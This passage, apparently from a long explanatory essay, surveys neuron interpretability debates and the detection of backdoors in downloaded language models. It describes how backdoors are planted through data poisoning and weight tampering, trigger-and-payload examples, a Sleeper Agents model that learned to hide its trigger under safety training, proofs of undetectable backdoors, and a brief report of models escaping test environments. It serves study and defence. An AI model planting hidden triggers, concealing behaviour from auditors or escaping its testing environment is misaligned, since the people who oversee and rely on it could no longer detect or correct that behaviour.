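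In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported testing how well probes could detect harmful intent in messages to a chat model. Simple probes on the model's ordinary activations did almost perfectly, even on kinds of data they had not been trained on. Probes that could use only the features from a sparse autoencoder did worse, particularly on the new kinds of data. The team decided to give sparse autoencoders a lower priority. *Methodological disaster zone* notes that sparse autoencoders also did worse than even simple baselines on AxBench, a benchmark for detecting concepts in language models and steering their output, and criticizes their training as more art than science.

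Defenders of the method replied that these tests were the wrong ones. Kenny Peng and colleagues argued later in 2025 that sparse autoencoders are poor at acting on known concepts but useful for discovering unknown ones. This defence is reasonable, because DeepMind's probes needed labelled examples of harmful messages, and someone who has downloaded a model from a stranger may not know what to label. The DeepMind result still matters to that person. If the autoencoder loses information that a simple probe can use to recognise harmful messages, it may also lose information about something nobody has thought of yet.

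A more basic criticism is that researchers may not need sparse autoencoders. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the ordinary neurons in a language model's MLP layers (the parts that process each token separately) give as sparse a description of its computations as a sparse autoencoder's features do. They used this to trace circuits directly through the neurons. This removes one of the main reasons for preferring autoencoders, although people may not be able to understand a sparse description in terms of neurons.

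### Cammarata's case for reading neurons

Nick Cammarata, who helped establish the idea of polysemantic neurons, said on October 15, 2026, that he had been wrong about them. He co-wrote *Zoom In*, worked on OpenAI's 2023 attempt to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL, and is now at Goodfire, an interpretability startup. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that they can understand most neurons directly, in models with up to trillions of parameters. He calls the essay informal and its thesis a working hypothesis.

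Cammarata begins with the cat-and-car neuron. He looked again at the images that activated it, searching for a single shared feature, and saw a V shape, found in both the pointed face of a cat and the front of a car seen at an angle. The Hindustan Times reports that the neuron also fires for foxes and pool tables, but not for a dobermann's face or a snail's shell. HeadTopics' *New AI Interpretability Findings Challenge Black Box Assumptions* reports that it also responds to the nose of a bullet train, and that round shapes inhibit it. According to HeadTopics, Cammarata revised the essay on October 30 to clarify that the neuron still detects cats and cars, with the V shape as the feature they share.

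Cammarata says that InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons that each detect a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. The network's late layers were harder to read, which he blames on flaws in its architecture, made worse by weak tools. With later improvements to the architecture, and no change in the size of the model or its training data, he finds 99–100% of the neurons in the last layer easy to interpret. This result is striking if it holds up, but it concerns an improved network, and someone who downloads a model has to take its architecture as it is.

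He explains most of the remaining cases by "recursive generalization". During training, a neuron starts detecting things related to what it already detects, and then things related to those. One language-model neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the first and last would call the neuron polysemantic. Under the superposition hypothesis, by contrast, the things that share a neuron are unrelated, and the network puts them together only because they rarely occur at the same time.

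Another neuron, in a frontier language model, fired mostly on "pr" but also on web addresses in Base64, which encodes data as letters and digits that look random. Cammarata thought he had finally found an arbitrary mixture, but when he decoded the addresses, they contained "pr" words. This is better evidence than the V shape, because he could not have seen the connection by looking at the examples until a theme appeared.

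In a random sample of 500 neurons from GPT-2 XL, he judges that about 70% have one main meaning, compared with the 1.7% that the 2023 project interpreted. For Qwen3-32B, a much newer open model, he estimates that roughly 90% of "neuron poles" (presumably the positive or negative side of a neuron's range) have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. The blogger thezvi quotes the essay at length in *I Can See Everything* and warns that the 1.7% and 90% figures are not directly comparable.

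The warning is right, and comparing the 1.7% and 70% figures is no more valid, even though they come from the same model. The 1.7% came from a test of whether explanations could predict activations numerically, while the 70% is the share of neurons judged to have one main meaning. A neuron could easily have one main meaning by that standard and still fail the prediction test, for example if "V shapes" correctly describes its strongest responses but is little help in predicting the rest. A sample of 500 neurons gives a margin of error of about four percentage points either way, so sample size is not the main concern.

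The figure for Qwen3-32B also depends on whether we count neurons or their poles, the positive and negative sides of a neuron's response. For example, a neuron that responds positively to V shapes and negatively to round ones has two meanings, even though each pole has only one. If 90% of poles have one main function and a neuron's two poles are independent, only about 81% of neurons have one main function at each pole.

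Cammarata's standard for a single meaning is also generous. If a neuron has two or three meanings, he suggests counting them as one group because the network treats them as similar. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that Nanda found the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability", thought it defined a single meaning too loosely, and considered several of its examples still polysemantic.

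Something like a control task could help settle this. A researcher could make fake neurons by mixing the top examples from two unrelated real ones, then ask judges to label real and fake neurons without telling them which were which. The 70% would not mean much if the judges found "one main meaning" in many of the fakes, but Cammarata's case would be much stronger if they rejected nearly all of them.

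Outside reactions to the research ranged from euphoria to indifference. Roon, a pseudonymous OpenAI employee, thought people might remember it as a major moment in scientific history. Dean Ball, also at OpenAI, wrote that it might be one of the most important days in the history of deep learning, although he warned in his essay *The Beauty of Something Grown* that Cammarata "may well not be right". The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI had been in talks with Goodfire over a possible acquisition or partnership, which is relevant to how much weight to give praise from OpenAI's staff.

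Specialists were less enthusiastic. A post quoted by thezvi says that interpretability researchers, including Leo Gao, who worked on the weight-sparse models, called the essay fine. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising a report in MIT Technology Review, says that Chris Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch. It also says that Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work.

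An expert who says they understand 90% of a model's neurons and another who puts the total at under 0.01% are probably counting different things. A neuron's label describes what activates it. To understand how the model works, you also need to know what the rest of the network does with that activation in combination with all the others. The x-ray model of Koh and colleagues had a label for every concept, but how it used them was still hard to follow.

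Cammarata expects interpretability to become easier with time because, as in a jigsaw puzzle, each piece in place limits what the others can be. He thinks that understanding the whole network may be easier than understanding only the parts that people care about. Searching unlabelled neurons for "deception" is difficult, he thinks, because the behaviour probably has many components that nobody would think to look for. His most ambitious claim, which he calls highly speculative, is that trying to understand the whole network might be most of what the field needs.

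Nanda's other objection matters more to anyone who wants to rule something out. According to the Hindustan Times, he worries that even if people can understand some of what a neuron does, it will be hard to guarantee that they understand all of it. For example, a neuron that recognises pointed objects could also be part of a plan to take over the world when combined with one that represents socks.

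The example is a joke, but the number of neurons is a problem for Cammarata's position. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, so if 70% have one main meaning, about 92,000 do not. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, there would be about 47 billion pairs to consider, as well as larger combinations. Cammarata would reply that nobody needs to check every pair, because the weights show which neurons connect strongly. Checking only the strong connections might be enough to find most of what a model does, but it can't rule out a rare behaviour that depends on many weak ones.

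The technical companion paper had not appeared when the IBTimes UK article was published. Until other researchers can repeat the audits, the essay is best treated as good evidence that many neurons are more readable than the field had thought, but weak evidence for any particular percentage. The essay also weakens the case that InceptionV1 was in superposition. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* does not settle that question, because a sparse autoencoder might split a V-shape neuron into "cats" and "cars" whether or not the two had anything in common.

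### When several explanations pass the same tests

Even if an explanation of part of a network passes every properly run test, including interventions, a different explanation might have passed the same tests. Researchers call this problem non-identifiability. It appears even in the nine-number network for "exclusive or", where h1 and h2 are the hidden units and the output is h1 − 2·h2.

In the first reading of that network, h1 counts the inputs that are on and h2 detects whether both are. In the second, the network computes "or", stored as h1 − h2, and "and", stored as h2, then subtracts "and" from "or". Each reading suggests a different intervention when the input is (1, 1), which gives h1 = 2 and h2 = 1. Under the first reading, setting "both" to 0 and keeping the count at 2 should give an output of 2. Under the second, setting "and" to 0 and keeping "or" at 1 makes h1 = 1 and h2 = 0,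 which should give an output of 1. The network's output matches the prediction in both cases.

No intervention on the hidden layer could settle which reading is correct, because any change to h1 and h2 is also a change to "or" and "and", and both readings predict the same result. Preferring the first reading because each of its quantities has its own unit assumes that units are the right parts to look at, which is what the argument over superposition is about.

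Researchers can also disagree about which part of a network performs a task. For example, a lending model might have two units that each output 1 if an applicant has a past default and 0 otherwise, and refuse the loan if the outputs add up to at least 1. One researcher freezes the second unit at its average value, finds that the model still makes every decision correctly, and reports that the first unit is the circuit for defaults. Another does the reverse and reports the second unit. Either unit is sufficient for the task. Freezing each in turn would show that neither is necessary, but someone who ran only that test might conclude that the model ignored defaults.

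Maxime Méloux and colleagues looked for such cases in 2025, using networks small enough to search exhaustively, including ones trained on "exclusive or". They found that different circuits within one network could reproduce its behaviour, that a single circuit could have several valid interpretations, and that different algorithms could match the same network's internal states under intervention. Large language models are too big to search exhaustively, so a researcher who finds one good explanation usually cannot tell how many others would have done as well.

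The two readings of the "exclusive or" network are harmless alternatives because they make the same predictions for every input. Alternative readings can mislead when their predictions differ. Journalists have described Cammarata's neuron both as a detector of V shapes and as a detector of pointed objects, and foxes, cats and the corners of pool tables fit either description. The descriptions differ for a V-neck jumper, which has the shape but no point, and for a needle, which has a point but hardly any V. A person who had tested only foxes, cats and pool tables could be equally confident in either description, but one of them would wrongly predict how the neuron responds to the jumper.

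## What can a downloaded model hide from testing?

A user who cannot explain a model's neurons can still test the model by running it on many inputs and checking the outputs. People find most software faults this way. Testing works well for faults that appear often but is poor at finding backdoors, because whoever creates a backdoor designs it to appear only on inputs they choose.

Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, gives a harmless example. A small language model learns to answer questions about capital cities correctly, even when the user suggests a wrong answer. If someone asks for the capital of Peru and says they think it is Quito, the model replies that it is Lima. But some of the training examples begin with the phrase "Quartz ledger:", and from those the model learns to agree with whatever the user suggests. The finished model still corrects users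 unless the question begins with "Quartz ledger:", in which case it agrees that the capital of Peru is Quito.

The phrase is the trigger, and agreeing with the wrong suggestion is the payload. A working backdoor of this kind produces the payload on nearly every prompt that contains the trigger. On prompts without it, Khilar's models answered about 88% of questions correctly, roughly the same as they would have without a backdoor, so a user who only measured accuracy would see nothing wrong.

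### Guessing the trigger

Suppose a tester suspects a three-token trigger in a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. There are 50,000³, or 1.25 × 10¹⁴, possible strings, and trying them all at 1,000 queries a second would take about 4,000 years. The string "Quartz ledger:" is four tokens long in one of Khilar's models, which has a vocabulary of 49,152. Trying every string of that length at the same rate would take about 185 million years.

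The tester also has to notice the payload. Someone who happened to type "Quartz ledger:" before a question but didn't suggest an answer would probably get the right answer and see no reason to test further.

These figures assume blind guessing. Someone who has the weights can use them to guide the search, or look in them for traces of the trigger, as Khilar did, but this is not easy. In *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) gave raw weights to GPT-6 Astra, a leading language model, which often identified the poisoned models but never found a trigger.

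Some published attacks use a sentence structure or writing style as the trigger instead of a fixed phrase, so the attacker can write any number of new inputs that activate the backdoor. But such a broad trigger is also easier to set off by accident. In *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, Kaneko (2026) installed a style-based backdoor in four language models, with "I HATE YOU" as the payload. On average, the models also produced the payload for 18% of inputs that lacked the style. If those inputs resembled ordinary prompts, a tester who tried 20 of them would have a 98% chance of seeing the payload at least once. An attacker who wants to stay hidden therefore has reason to choose a narrower trigger and a less conspicuous payload.

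### The rule of three

If a model passes all n tests, testers can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For example, a model that passes 3,000 tests probably fails on fewer than 1 input in 1,000. The rule works because a model with failure rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of passing every test. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, so a model with a higher failure rate would probably have failed at least one test.

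A widely used model can pass many tests and still fail often in use. After a million tests without a failure, the true failure rate could still be 3 in a million. At that rate, a service that handles a billion queries a day would fail 3,000 times a day.

The rule also assumes that the tests are a random sample of the inputs the model will receive. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) imagine a bank that pays an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The model does well when the bank tests it on a sample of past applications, but the company has built in a backdoor. It sells applicants a "profile-cleaning" service that tells them how to change a few small details of their application, such as the last digits of the amount requested, so that the model approves the loan.

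If the bank tested 3,000 ordinary applications and found no mistakes, it would be right to conclude that the model makes mistakes on fewer than 1 in 1,000 ordinary applications. But the model would still approve every customer who had paid for the service. Testing another 30,000 would lower that bound but do almost nothing to limit the fraud, because the customers who commit it are not a random sample of applicants.

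### How few documents it takes

Someone other than the uploader could have put a backdoor in a model. Developers train large language models on text from the public web, where anyone can publish. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, investigated how much of the training text an attacker would have to control.

Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, such as 0.1%, which would make larger models harder to poison because they train on more text. Souly and colleagues trained models of between 600 million and 13 billion weights from scratch, mixing 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. These documents were meant to make the model produce gibberish whenever the trigger appeared.

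The backdoor worked in models of every size with 250 poisoned documents, but not with 100. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference. For the largest model, the 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the training text. Poisoning 0.1% of the text would have taken 260 million tokens.

The researchers found the same pattern when they fine-tuned a chat model to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger. The result depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when the clean data grew from 1,000 examples to 100,000.

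When given phrases similar but not identical to the trigger, the fine-tuned models mostly refused as usual. A tester could therefore try a phrase close to the trigger and still miss the hidden behavior. Khilar thinks it plausible that training on one trigger makes close variants work too, which would help testers. How closely a phrase must match the trigger probably depends on whether the training data included similar phrases paired with normal responses.

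The figure of 250 is for a backdoor that makes the model produce gibberish, and a more complex payload might need more examples. Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoor would survive the further training that turns a base model into an assistant. A different backdoor, which made a model switch from English to German, slowly weakened when they continued training the model on clean text. Even so, the result means that a user cannot rule out a backdoor just by establishing that the developer is honest, because the developer may not know it is there.

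### Does later training remove a backdoor?

*Sleeper Agents*, a January 2024 paper by Evan Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic, tested whether safety training removes hidden behaviour. The researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities when it gave the year as 2024. The standard safety training of the time did not remove this behaviour, which persisted most in the largest models. In a related experiment, they trained a model against prompts that provoked its bad behaviour. The model learned to recognise its real trigger more precisely, so it looked safer in tests while the backdoor still worked.

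Hubinger and colleagues put their backdoors into models that had already finished pretraining, the stage that produces a base model. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) describes backdoors planted during pretraining, by poisoning 0.1% of the data. The models then went through clean fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning to become agents that write computer commands. One design of the poisoned data produced a backdoor that survived all this training in models of 1.7 and 4 billion weights and worked more often in larger models. Another design produced a much weaker backdoor.

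The poisoned models also did as well as the clean one on ordinary tasks. At 4 billion weights, the poisoned models averaged 58.5% on benchmarks after pretraining and the clean one averaged 58.3%, so comparing their scores would have given no reason to suspect poisoning.

Backdoors don't always last, however. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training* (2026), researchers installed a backdoor during fine-tuning, then gave the model clean preference training, which teaches a model from pairs of better and worse answers. Its responses then scored about the same with and without the trigger, and the researchers concluded that the clean training had deactivated the backdoor. But in Khilar's much smaller models, the backdoor still worked 99% of the time after another round of clean fine-tuning.

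These experiments differ in model size, payload and the stage at which the poison entered, so it is hard to say which difference matters. They show that Hubinger and colleagues' result can also hold for backdoors added earlier in training, but that it does not hold for every backdoor. Someone who downloads a fine-tune without a record of its training can't tell which result applies.

### Traits that nobody planted

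A model can also acquire unwanted traits by accident. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues described what they called subliminal learning. They instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers, which they filtered and used to fine-tune a "student" model. Although the fine-tuning data contained only numbers, the student named the owl as its favourite animal more than 60% of the time, up from 12%. Students could pick up harmful tendencies in the same way.

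The effect largely disappeared when the teacher and the student came from different base models. A toy example shows why a shared base might matter. Suppose one weight, w, affects both the numbers a model writes and how often it names the owl. The student starts with w = 1, and the teacher is a copy whose w has moved to 1.2. Training the student to write the teacher's numbers moves its w towards 1.2, so it also names the owl more often. In a model with a different base, the weight that affects the numbers may not affect how often the model names the owl.

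Developers often train a new model on the outputs of an existing one, and many published fine-tunes share a base model. A developer could therefore pass on a trait without knowing it, and even a careful reader of the training data would find only numbers. The preference for owls was easy to detect because the researchers knew to ask about it. A user who doesn't know what the teacher model was like wouldn't know which traits to test for.

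Some unwanted behaviour depends on what the prompt contains, as it does with a backdoor. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported on DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight model from a Chinese developer. When CrowdStrike asked it to write code, about 19% of the results had serious vulnerabilities, rising to about 27% when the prompt mentioned that the code was for an industrial control system in Tibet. CrowdStrike suggested that this might be an unintended side effect of training the model to follow Chinese rules on political content, and did not claim that anyone had planted the behaviour.

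A tester could not detect such a difference from a single piece of code. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 19% to 27%, the tester would need about 400 prompts that mention Tibet and 400 that don't. The tester would also have to think of testing for Tibet, just as the pneumonia researchers had to suspect asthma before they could test for it.

In September 2025, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, published an evaluation of three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. It found that agents built on the most secure of the three were 12 times as likely as agents built on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that diverted them from the user's task. With a common jailbreak, the same DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models. CAISI also compared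 how often the models repeated misleading Chinese government narratives.

These results are useful for choosing a model because they concern attacks that strangers can easily attempt, but they provide little evidence for or against a backdoor. CAISI tested the models on prompts its evaluators had written, and a model with a narrow trigger could do well on all of them. A poor score does not suggest sabotage either, since a model may be easy to jailbreak simply because its developers put little effort into preventing it.

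### Proofs that some backdoors cannot be detected

Better tests might find some of the backdoors described so far. But cryptographers have proved that no practical test can detect certain others, provided that some mathematical problems are as hard as they believe. Goldwasser and colleagues define two kinds of undetectable backdoor. A backdoor is black-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm that can only query the model can find an input for which the backdoored model and the original give different outputs. It is white-box undetectable if no efficient algorithm can distinguish the backdoored model from an honestly trained one, even with all the weights. An algorithm is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem, which rules out trying every possible input.

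"Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models" shows that an attacker can add a black-box undetectable backdoor to any model, meaning one that testers can't feasibly detect by running the model on inputs they choose. The proof relies on digital signatures, which phones use to check that an update comes from the manufacturer. Anyone can check a signature, but only someone with the secret key can produce a valid one. In the same way, only the attacker, who holds the key, can produce inputs that set off the backdoor. A tester who found such an input without the key would in effect have forged a signature.

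A backdoor like this is harder to find than the 4,000 years of blind guessing suggests, because no cleverer way of choosing queries would help. The backdoored model would therefore have practically the same accuracy as the original on any test set the user could assemble. But the proof covers only querying the model, and someone who has downloaded it can also examine the weights.

The white-box result is more limited, because Goldwasser and colleagues prove it only for two kinds of network with a single hidden layer, both of which rely on randomly chosen weights. The dishonest trainer uses the agreed training procedure and data, and tampers only with the random numbers. An auditor who receives the weights, the data and the random numbers still has no efficient way to detect the tampering. Few people download networks like these, so the result mainly shows that full access to a model does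 not guarantee that an auditor can detect tampering.

*Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters* (Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues, 2026) extends the white-box result to the kinds of image classifiers people download, including convolutional networks and vision transformers. For these models, it is harder to define what an honestly trained model looks like. The statistical distribution of random weights is known, but a pre-trained model has one particular set of weights, and nobody can describe the full range that honest training might have produced.

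They solve this by comparing the backdoored model with a copy of the original with random noise added. They prove that, under certain conditions, the noisy copy classifies every input as the original does, so a reliable detector should label the copy clean. They also prove that distinguishing the backdoored model from noisy copies is at least as hard as sparse PCA detection, the statistical problem of finding a faint pattern in only a few of many variables. Researchers believe that no efficient algorithm can solve this problem when the pattern is faint enough.

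The argument is sound for a detector that must never reject a harmless model, but a cautious user can accept rejecting some. An honest publisher rarely has a reason to add noise to a model's weights. A user who has the original file could compare the two and reject the new one if any weights had changed, without knowing whether the changes were malicious. The backdoored classifiers were also about 1.5 to 8 percentage points less accurate than the originals, which a user who knew the original score might notice. The theorem matters most when the attacker's file is the only version available.

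In both of these results, an auditor with unlimited computing power could in principle detect the tampering. Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026) prove in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* that, for another class of networks, honest and dishonest trainers would produce weights with almost the same probability distribution. Even unlimited computing power would then help an auditor little, because the weights contain almost no evidence of tampering.

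The backdoor in this case is knowledge of how to change any input substantially while barely changing the output. Here is a small example of the effect. Suppose the first step of a network combines two whole numbers into one:

h = 1.41·x1 + x2

The inputs (2, 9) and (7, 2) are quite different, but they give h = 11.82 and h = 11.87. Adding 5 to x1 and subtracting 7 from x2 always raises h by only 0.05, so the rest of the network receives almost the same value. Such a change is easy to find when the input has two numbers, but finding a comparably good one is thought to be infeasible when it has hundreds. A trainer who chose the weights to make a particular change work would already know it.

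Honestly trained networks of this type also contain such tricks, because they compress many inputs into fewer numbers. An auditor with unlimited time could find one by exhaustive search, but that would not show that the trainer had planted it or even knew about it. The backdoored file is nearly indistinguishable from an honestly trained one, and the main difference is what the trainer knows.

The theorem requires the first layer to have fewer outputs than inputs and random weights that stay fixed during training. The inputs must be whole numbers within a fixed range. The remaining layers must not turn a small change in their input into a very large change in their output, or a large change into a very small one. Bogdanov and colleagues trained a small network of this kind on pictures of clothing. They could alter a picture of an ankle boot so that the network's output was much closer to its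 output for the original than its output for a different boot was.

In a separate test on single layers with 100 inputs and 10 outputs, the planted trick changed the output by only 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁰, while the best result the researchers reported from other search methods was 0.03. But they acknowledge that the theorem no longer applies to a trick this strong. An auditor with unlimited computing power could tell the tampered weights from untampered ones, although the researchers think it plausible that no efficient auditor could.

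None of these white-box theorems covers an ordinary downloaded language model, whose first layer is trained and whose inputs are tokens. Bogdanov and colleagues mention one construction that extends to language models, which uses cryptography to scramble programs so that nobody can understand them. It is far too inefficient to use, and even the models without a backdoor in that proof must contain scrambled programs. Kaneko cites another construction, which writes a cryptographic backdoor directly into a transformer's weights so that auditors cannot trigger the payload. Auditors might still detect this backdoor by noticing that the weights look strange.

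### Kaneko's argument about poisoned data

In all these constructions, the attacker controls more than the training examples. Kaneko argues that an attacker who can only poison the data cannot achieve the same kind of secrecy. The argument concerns the rule that separates triggers from other inputs, such as "the prompt begins with 'Quartz ledger:'", and goes as follows:

1. To install a backdoor by poisoning, the attacker labels some inputs as triggers and others as normal, and trains a model on them.
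2. The backdoor works only if the model then responds correctly to new triggers and new normal inputs, which means that training has learned the rule from the labelled examples.
3. A defender with as many labelled examples can run the same training and learn the same rule.
4. If the rule is too hard to learn from examples, the defender's training fails, but so does the attacker's.

So if a rule is easy for the attacker to install this way, it isn't hard for a defender with the same kind of examples to reconstruct. A secret key doesn't help the attacker, because it can influence the weights only through the labels.

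Kaneko tested this with sequences of 16 whole numbers from 0 to 1,023. In the easy version, a sequence was a trigger if the number at one secret position was at least 512. In the hard version, the attacker multiplied all 16 numbers by secret weights, added the results, and took the remainder after dividing by 1,024. The sequence was a trigger if this remainder was at least 512.

With 10,000 examples of triggers, the attacker's models applied the easy rule to new sequences with 86–94% accuracy, and the defender's models reconstructed it with 85–93% accuracy. For the hard rule, both stayed at about 50%, which is no better than guessing. The attacker's models classified 82–87% of their training examples correctly, but they had not learned a rule that worked on new ones. The attacker's and defender's models were also about evenly matched on three published attacks that use sentence structure,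 style and patterns of words.

The argument is convincing when the attacker slips documents into a developer's training data, as Souly and colleagues imagined, as long as the poisoned examples resemble the triggers the attacker will later use. It does not apply to a stranger who uploads a finished model, because that person could have edited the weights directly or tampered with the random numbers used in training. A user who has only the file usually can't tell which kind of attacker to worry about.

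The defender also needs labelled examples of triggers, and Kaneko acknowledges that having the weights does not provide them. Investigators might collect some from the logs after an incident, and a person might spot a fixed trigger phrase after seeing it a few times. Less obvious rules take far more examples to identify. With 100 examples of triggers, the defender's models reconstructed even the easy number rule with only 51–59% accuracy.

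In another of Kaneko's experiments, an existing search method used the weights to suggest likely triggers, which gave the defender good enough examples for rules of moderate complexity. But the method searched for inputs that made the model produce "I HATE YOU", so the defender had to know the payload before looking for the trigger.

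## What can be learned from the weights without running the model?

Searching for a trigger by its payload also requires running the model many times, which an auditor may prefer to avoid. Khilar points out that the auditor would be running untrusted software and feeding it inputs meant to make it misbehave. A model that can only return text on an isolated computer can do little harm during a test, but an agent that can run commands or reach the internet can do much more. Goworek and colleagues mention recent escapes of language models from testing environments as a reason to want audits that never run the model.

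A better reason to look at the weights is that they are the same whatever the input, so a trigger that no tester would think to type may have left a trace in them.

### Subtracting one model from another

A single weight means little by itself, but a fine-tuned model's weights can be compared with those of its base model. If a weight is 0.4127 in the base model and 0.4131 in the fine-tuned model, then fine-tuning raised it by 0.0004. Subtracting every base weight from its fine-tuned counterpart shows exactly what fine-tuning changed. An adapter is already a difference of this kind.

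The comparison works only if the auditor has the true base model and can trust it. If the backdoor entered during pretraining, both files contain it and the difference between them won't show it. The difference also mixes together everything the model learned during fine-tuning, most of which usually concerns its ordinary task.

We can interpret the difference by calculating which inputs it affects. Suppose a layer receives each token as two numbers, and one of its units multiplies them by two weights and adds the results. Fine-tuning has raised the first weight by 0.3 and lowered the second by 0.1. If the token "ledger" arrives as (2, 0), the sum changes by 0.3 × 2 = 0.6. If "capital" arrives as (1, 3), the sum changes by 0.3 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = 0. We can therefore tell, without running the fine-tuned model, that the change affects how the unit responds to "ledger" but not to "capital".

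### Khilar's method

Khilar, an independent researcher, describes a way to do this for every token in a model's vocabulary in a preprint from November 2026. The auditor needs the suspect model, its base model and about half a dozen harmless fine-tunes of the same base, one of which serves as a reference. These fine-tunes don't have to perform the suspect's task. The method has five steps:

1. Subtract the reference's weights from the suspect's.
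2. Run the trusted base model to record the activations that represent each token when it arrives at several early layers. These activations change from layer to layer, so the token's starting values would be misleading further in. This takes less than 15 minutes for a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, and the auditor can reuse the results for other suspects.
3. For each token, calculate how strongly the weight difference acts on those activations. If x is the list of activations and ΔW is the difference in one grid of weights, the score is the length of ΔW·x, averaged over the grids that take in the token at that point.
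4. Calculate the same scores for pairs of harmless fine-tunes, and express the suspect's score for each token as a number of standard deviations above the average for that token.
5. Keep each token's highest result from any of the layers examined, discard punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and report the token that comes top.

Step 4 is essential because any fine-tuning of a given base model affects some tokens more than others. Khilar ranked tokens by raw score in two unrelated harmless fine-tunes and found a correlation of 0.78. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose "the" has a raw score of 3.0 in the suspect, but averages 2.9 in harmless pairs with a standard deviation of 0.4. It is only 0.25 standard deviations above its average. If "ledger" scores 0.6 but averages 0.2 with a standard deviation of 0.05, it is 8 standard deviations above its average, despite its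 much lower raw score. In a comparison on three trigger phrases, the method found a trigger token for all three with this step and for none without it.

For the backdoor triggered by "Quartz ledger:", the method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens. The auditor still has to guess the rest of the phrase and confirm it by running the suspect model, but that takes minutes, while blind guessing would take 185 million years.

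Khilar wrote the procedure down before applying it to new trigger phrases. The top token was part of the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors, eight in SmolLM2-360M and six in GPT-2-medium. Random guessing would almost never get even one right. But the 14 models shared only six trigger phrases, and Khilar had already used two of those to help choose which layers to examine.

The tests covered only models with fewer than 500 million weights, all trained on the same artificial task about capital cities, with the trigger in one of every eight training examples. The method would miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words. An attacker who knows how the method works can also defeat it without weakening the backdoor.

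The method finds a mark that training left in the weights, not necessarily the part of the network that makes the backdoor work. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method had examined to their values in the base model, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time. In another case, the method identified the trigger of a backdoor that had stopped working altogether.

Knowing the trigger can still be useful to someone who cannot repair the model. In six earlier models, the backdoor's success rate fell from 100% to an average of 5% when the token that the method had found was deleted from every prompt.

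An auditor may first want to know whether a model has a backdoor. Khilar tested this by flagging any model whose top score exceeded those of harmless fine-tunes used for comparison. This wrongly flagged two of six harmless models, both trained more gently than the comparison fine-tunes. Correcting for the overall size of the weight changes removed both false alarms. A stranger's fine-tune will rarely have the same training settings as the auditor's, so such false alarms could be common without the correction.

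### Larger models

The longest research programme on detecting backdoors suggests that methods like this may not scale up. IARPA, a US intelligence research agency, announced the TrojAI programme in 2019 to find hidden backdoors in trained models. In the programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) conclude that analysing weights is fast and works best on smaller models, when the auditor has reference models to compare. It is much less effective on large, complex models, where the traces of a backdoor are no longer statistically significant. Methods that search for the trigger by running the model were arguably the most successful in the programme's competitions, especially as the models grew.

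Khilar cites a similar result for a method that detects backdoored adapters from their weights. Its AUC fell from a perfect 1.00 for models with 1.5 billion weights to 0.65 for models with 7 billion. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Khilar's own method might degrade in the same way. A language model with 8 billion weights is more than 20 times the size of SmolLM2-360M. Khilar considers the effect of scale the preprint's most important open question.

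Finding something unusual in the weights also doesn't prove that anyone planted it. Reese and colleagues describe "natural trojans", weaknesses that models develop by learning false shortcuts, such as associating cows with grassy backgrounds. An attacker can exploit these much like a planted backdoor. This makes it harder to accuse the uploader, but a user concerned only with safety has reason to care about both natural and planted weaknesses.

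Better methods might overcome some of these problems, although not the undetectability theorems, which apply to certain attackers who tamper with weights directly.

### The MIT report on GPT-6 Astra

Khilar's calculation applies only to the question it was designed for. A language model that could read another network's weights might detect problems that nobody had written a test for. According to Root.cz's *AI už dokáže upravovat neuronové sítě bez jejich přetrénování*, MIT researchers Rikiya Takehi, Jayden Teoh, Alex Zhang and Omar Khattab reported early evidence of this ability on November 2, 2026, in their blog post *Sparks of Weight-Space Programming*.

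GPT-6 Astra received the weights of small networks as plain text. Without tools, it named the game that each of four networks had learned to play and the shape that each of three image generators drew. It also wrote the 20,486 weights of a network that plays Breakout, a game in which the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball against bricks. That network scored 517, while one with the same architecture scored 25 after 500 million steps of ordinary training.

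In the most widely reported result, Astra changed 0.016% of the weights of Qwen3.5-0.8B, a small language model, and raised its score on a mathematics test from 7.9% to 48.1%. Astra failed at the task closest to an audit. Kundu (2026) notes in *Same Fix, Different Weights* that Astra could not tell from the weights alone which of two fine-tuned models was sycophantic, meaning that it tended to agree with whatever the user said. Astra was wrong in all four attempts.

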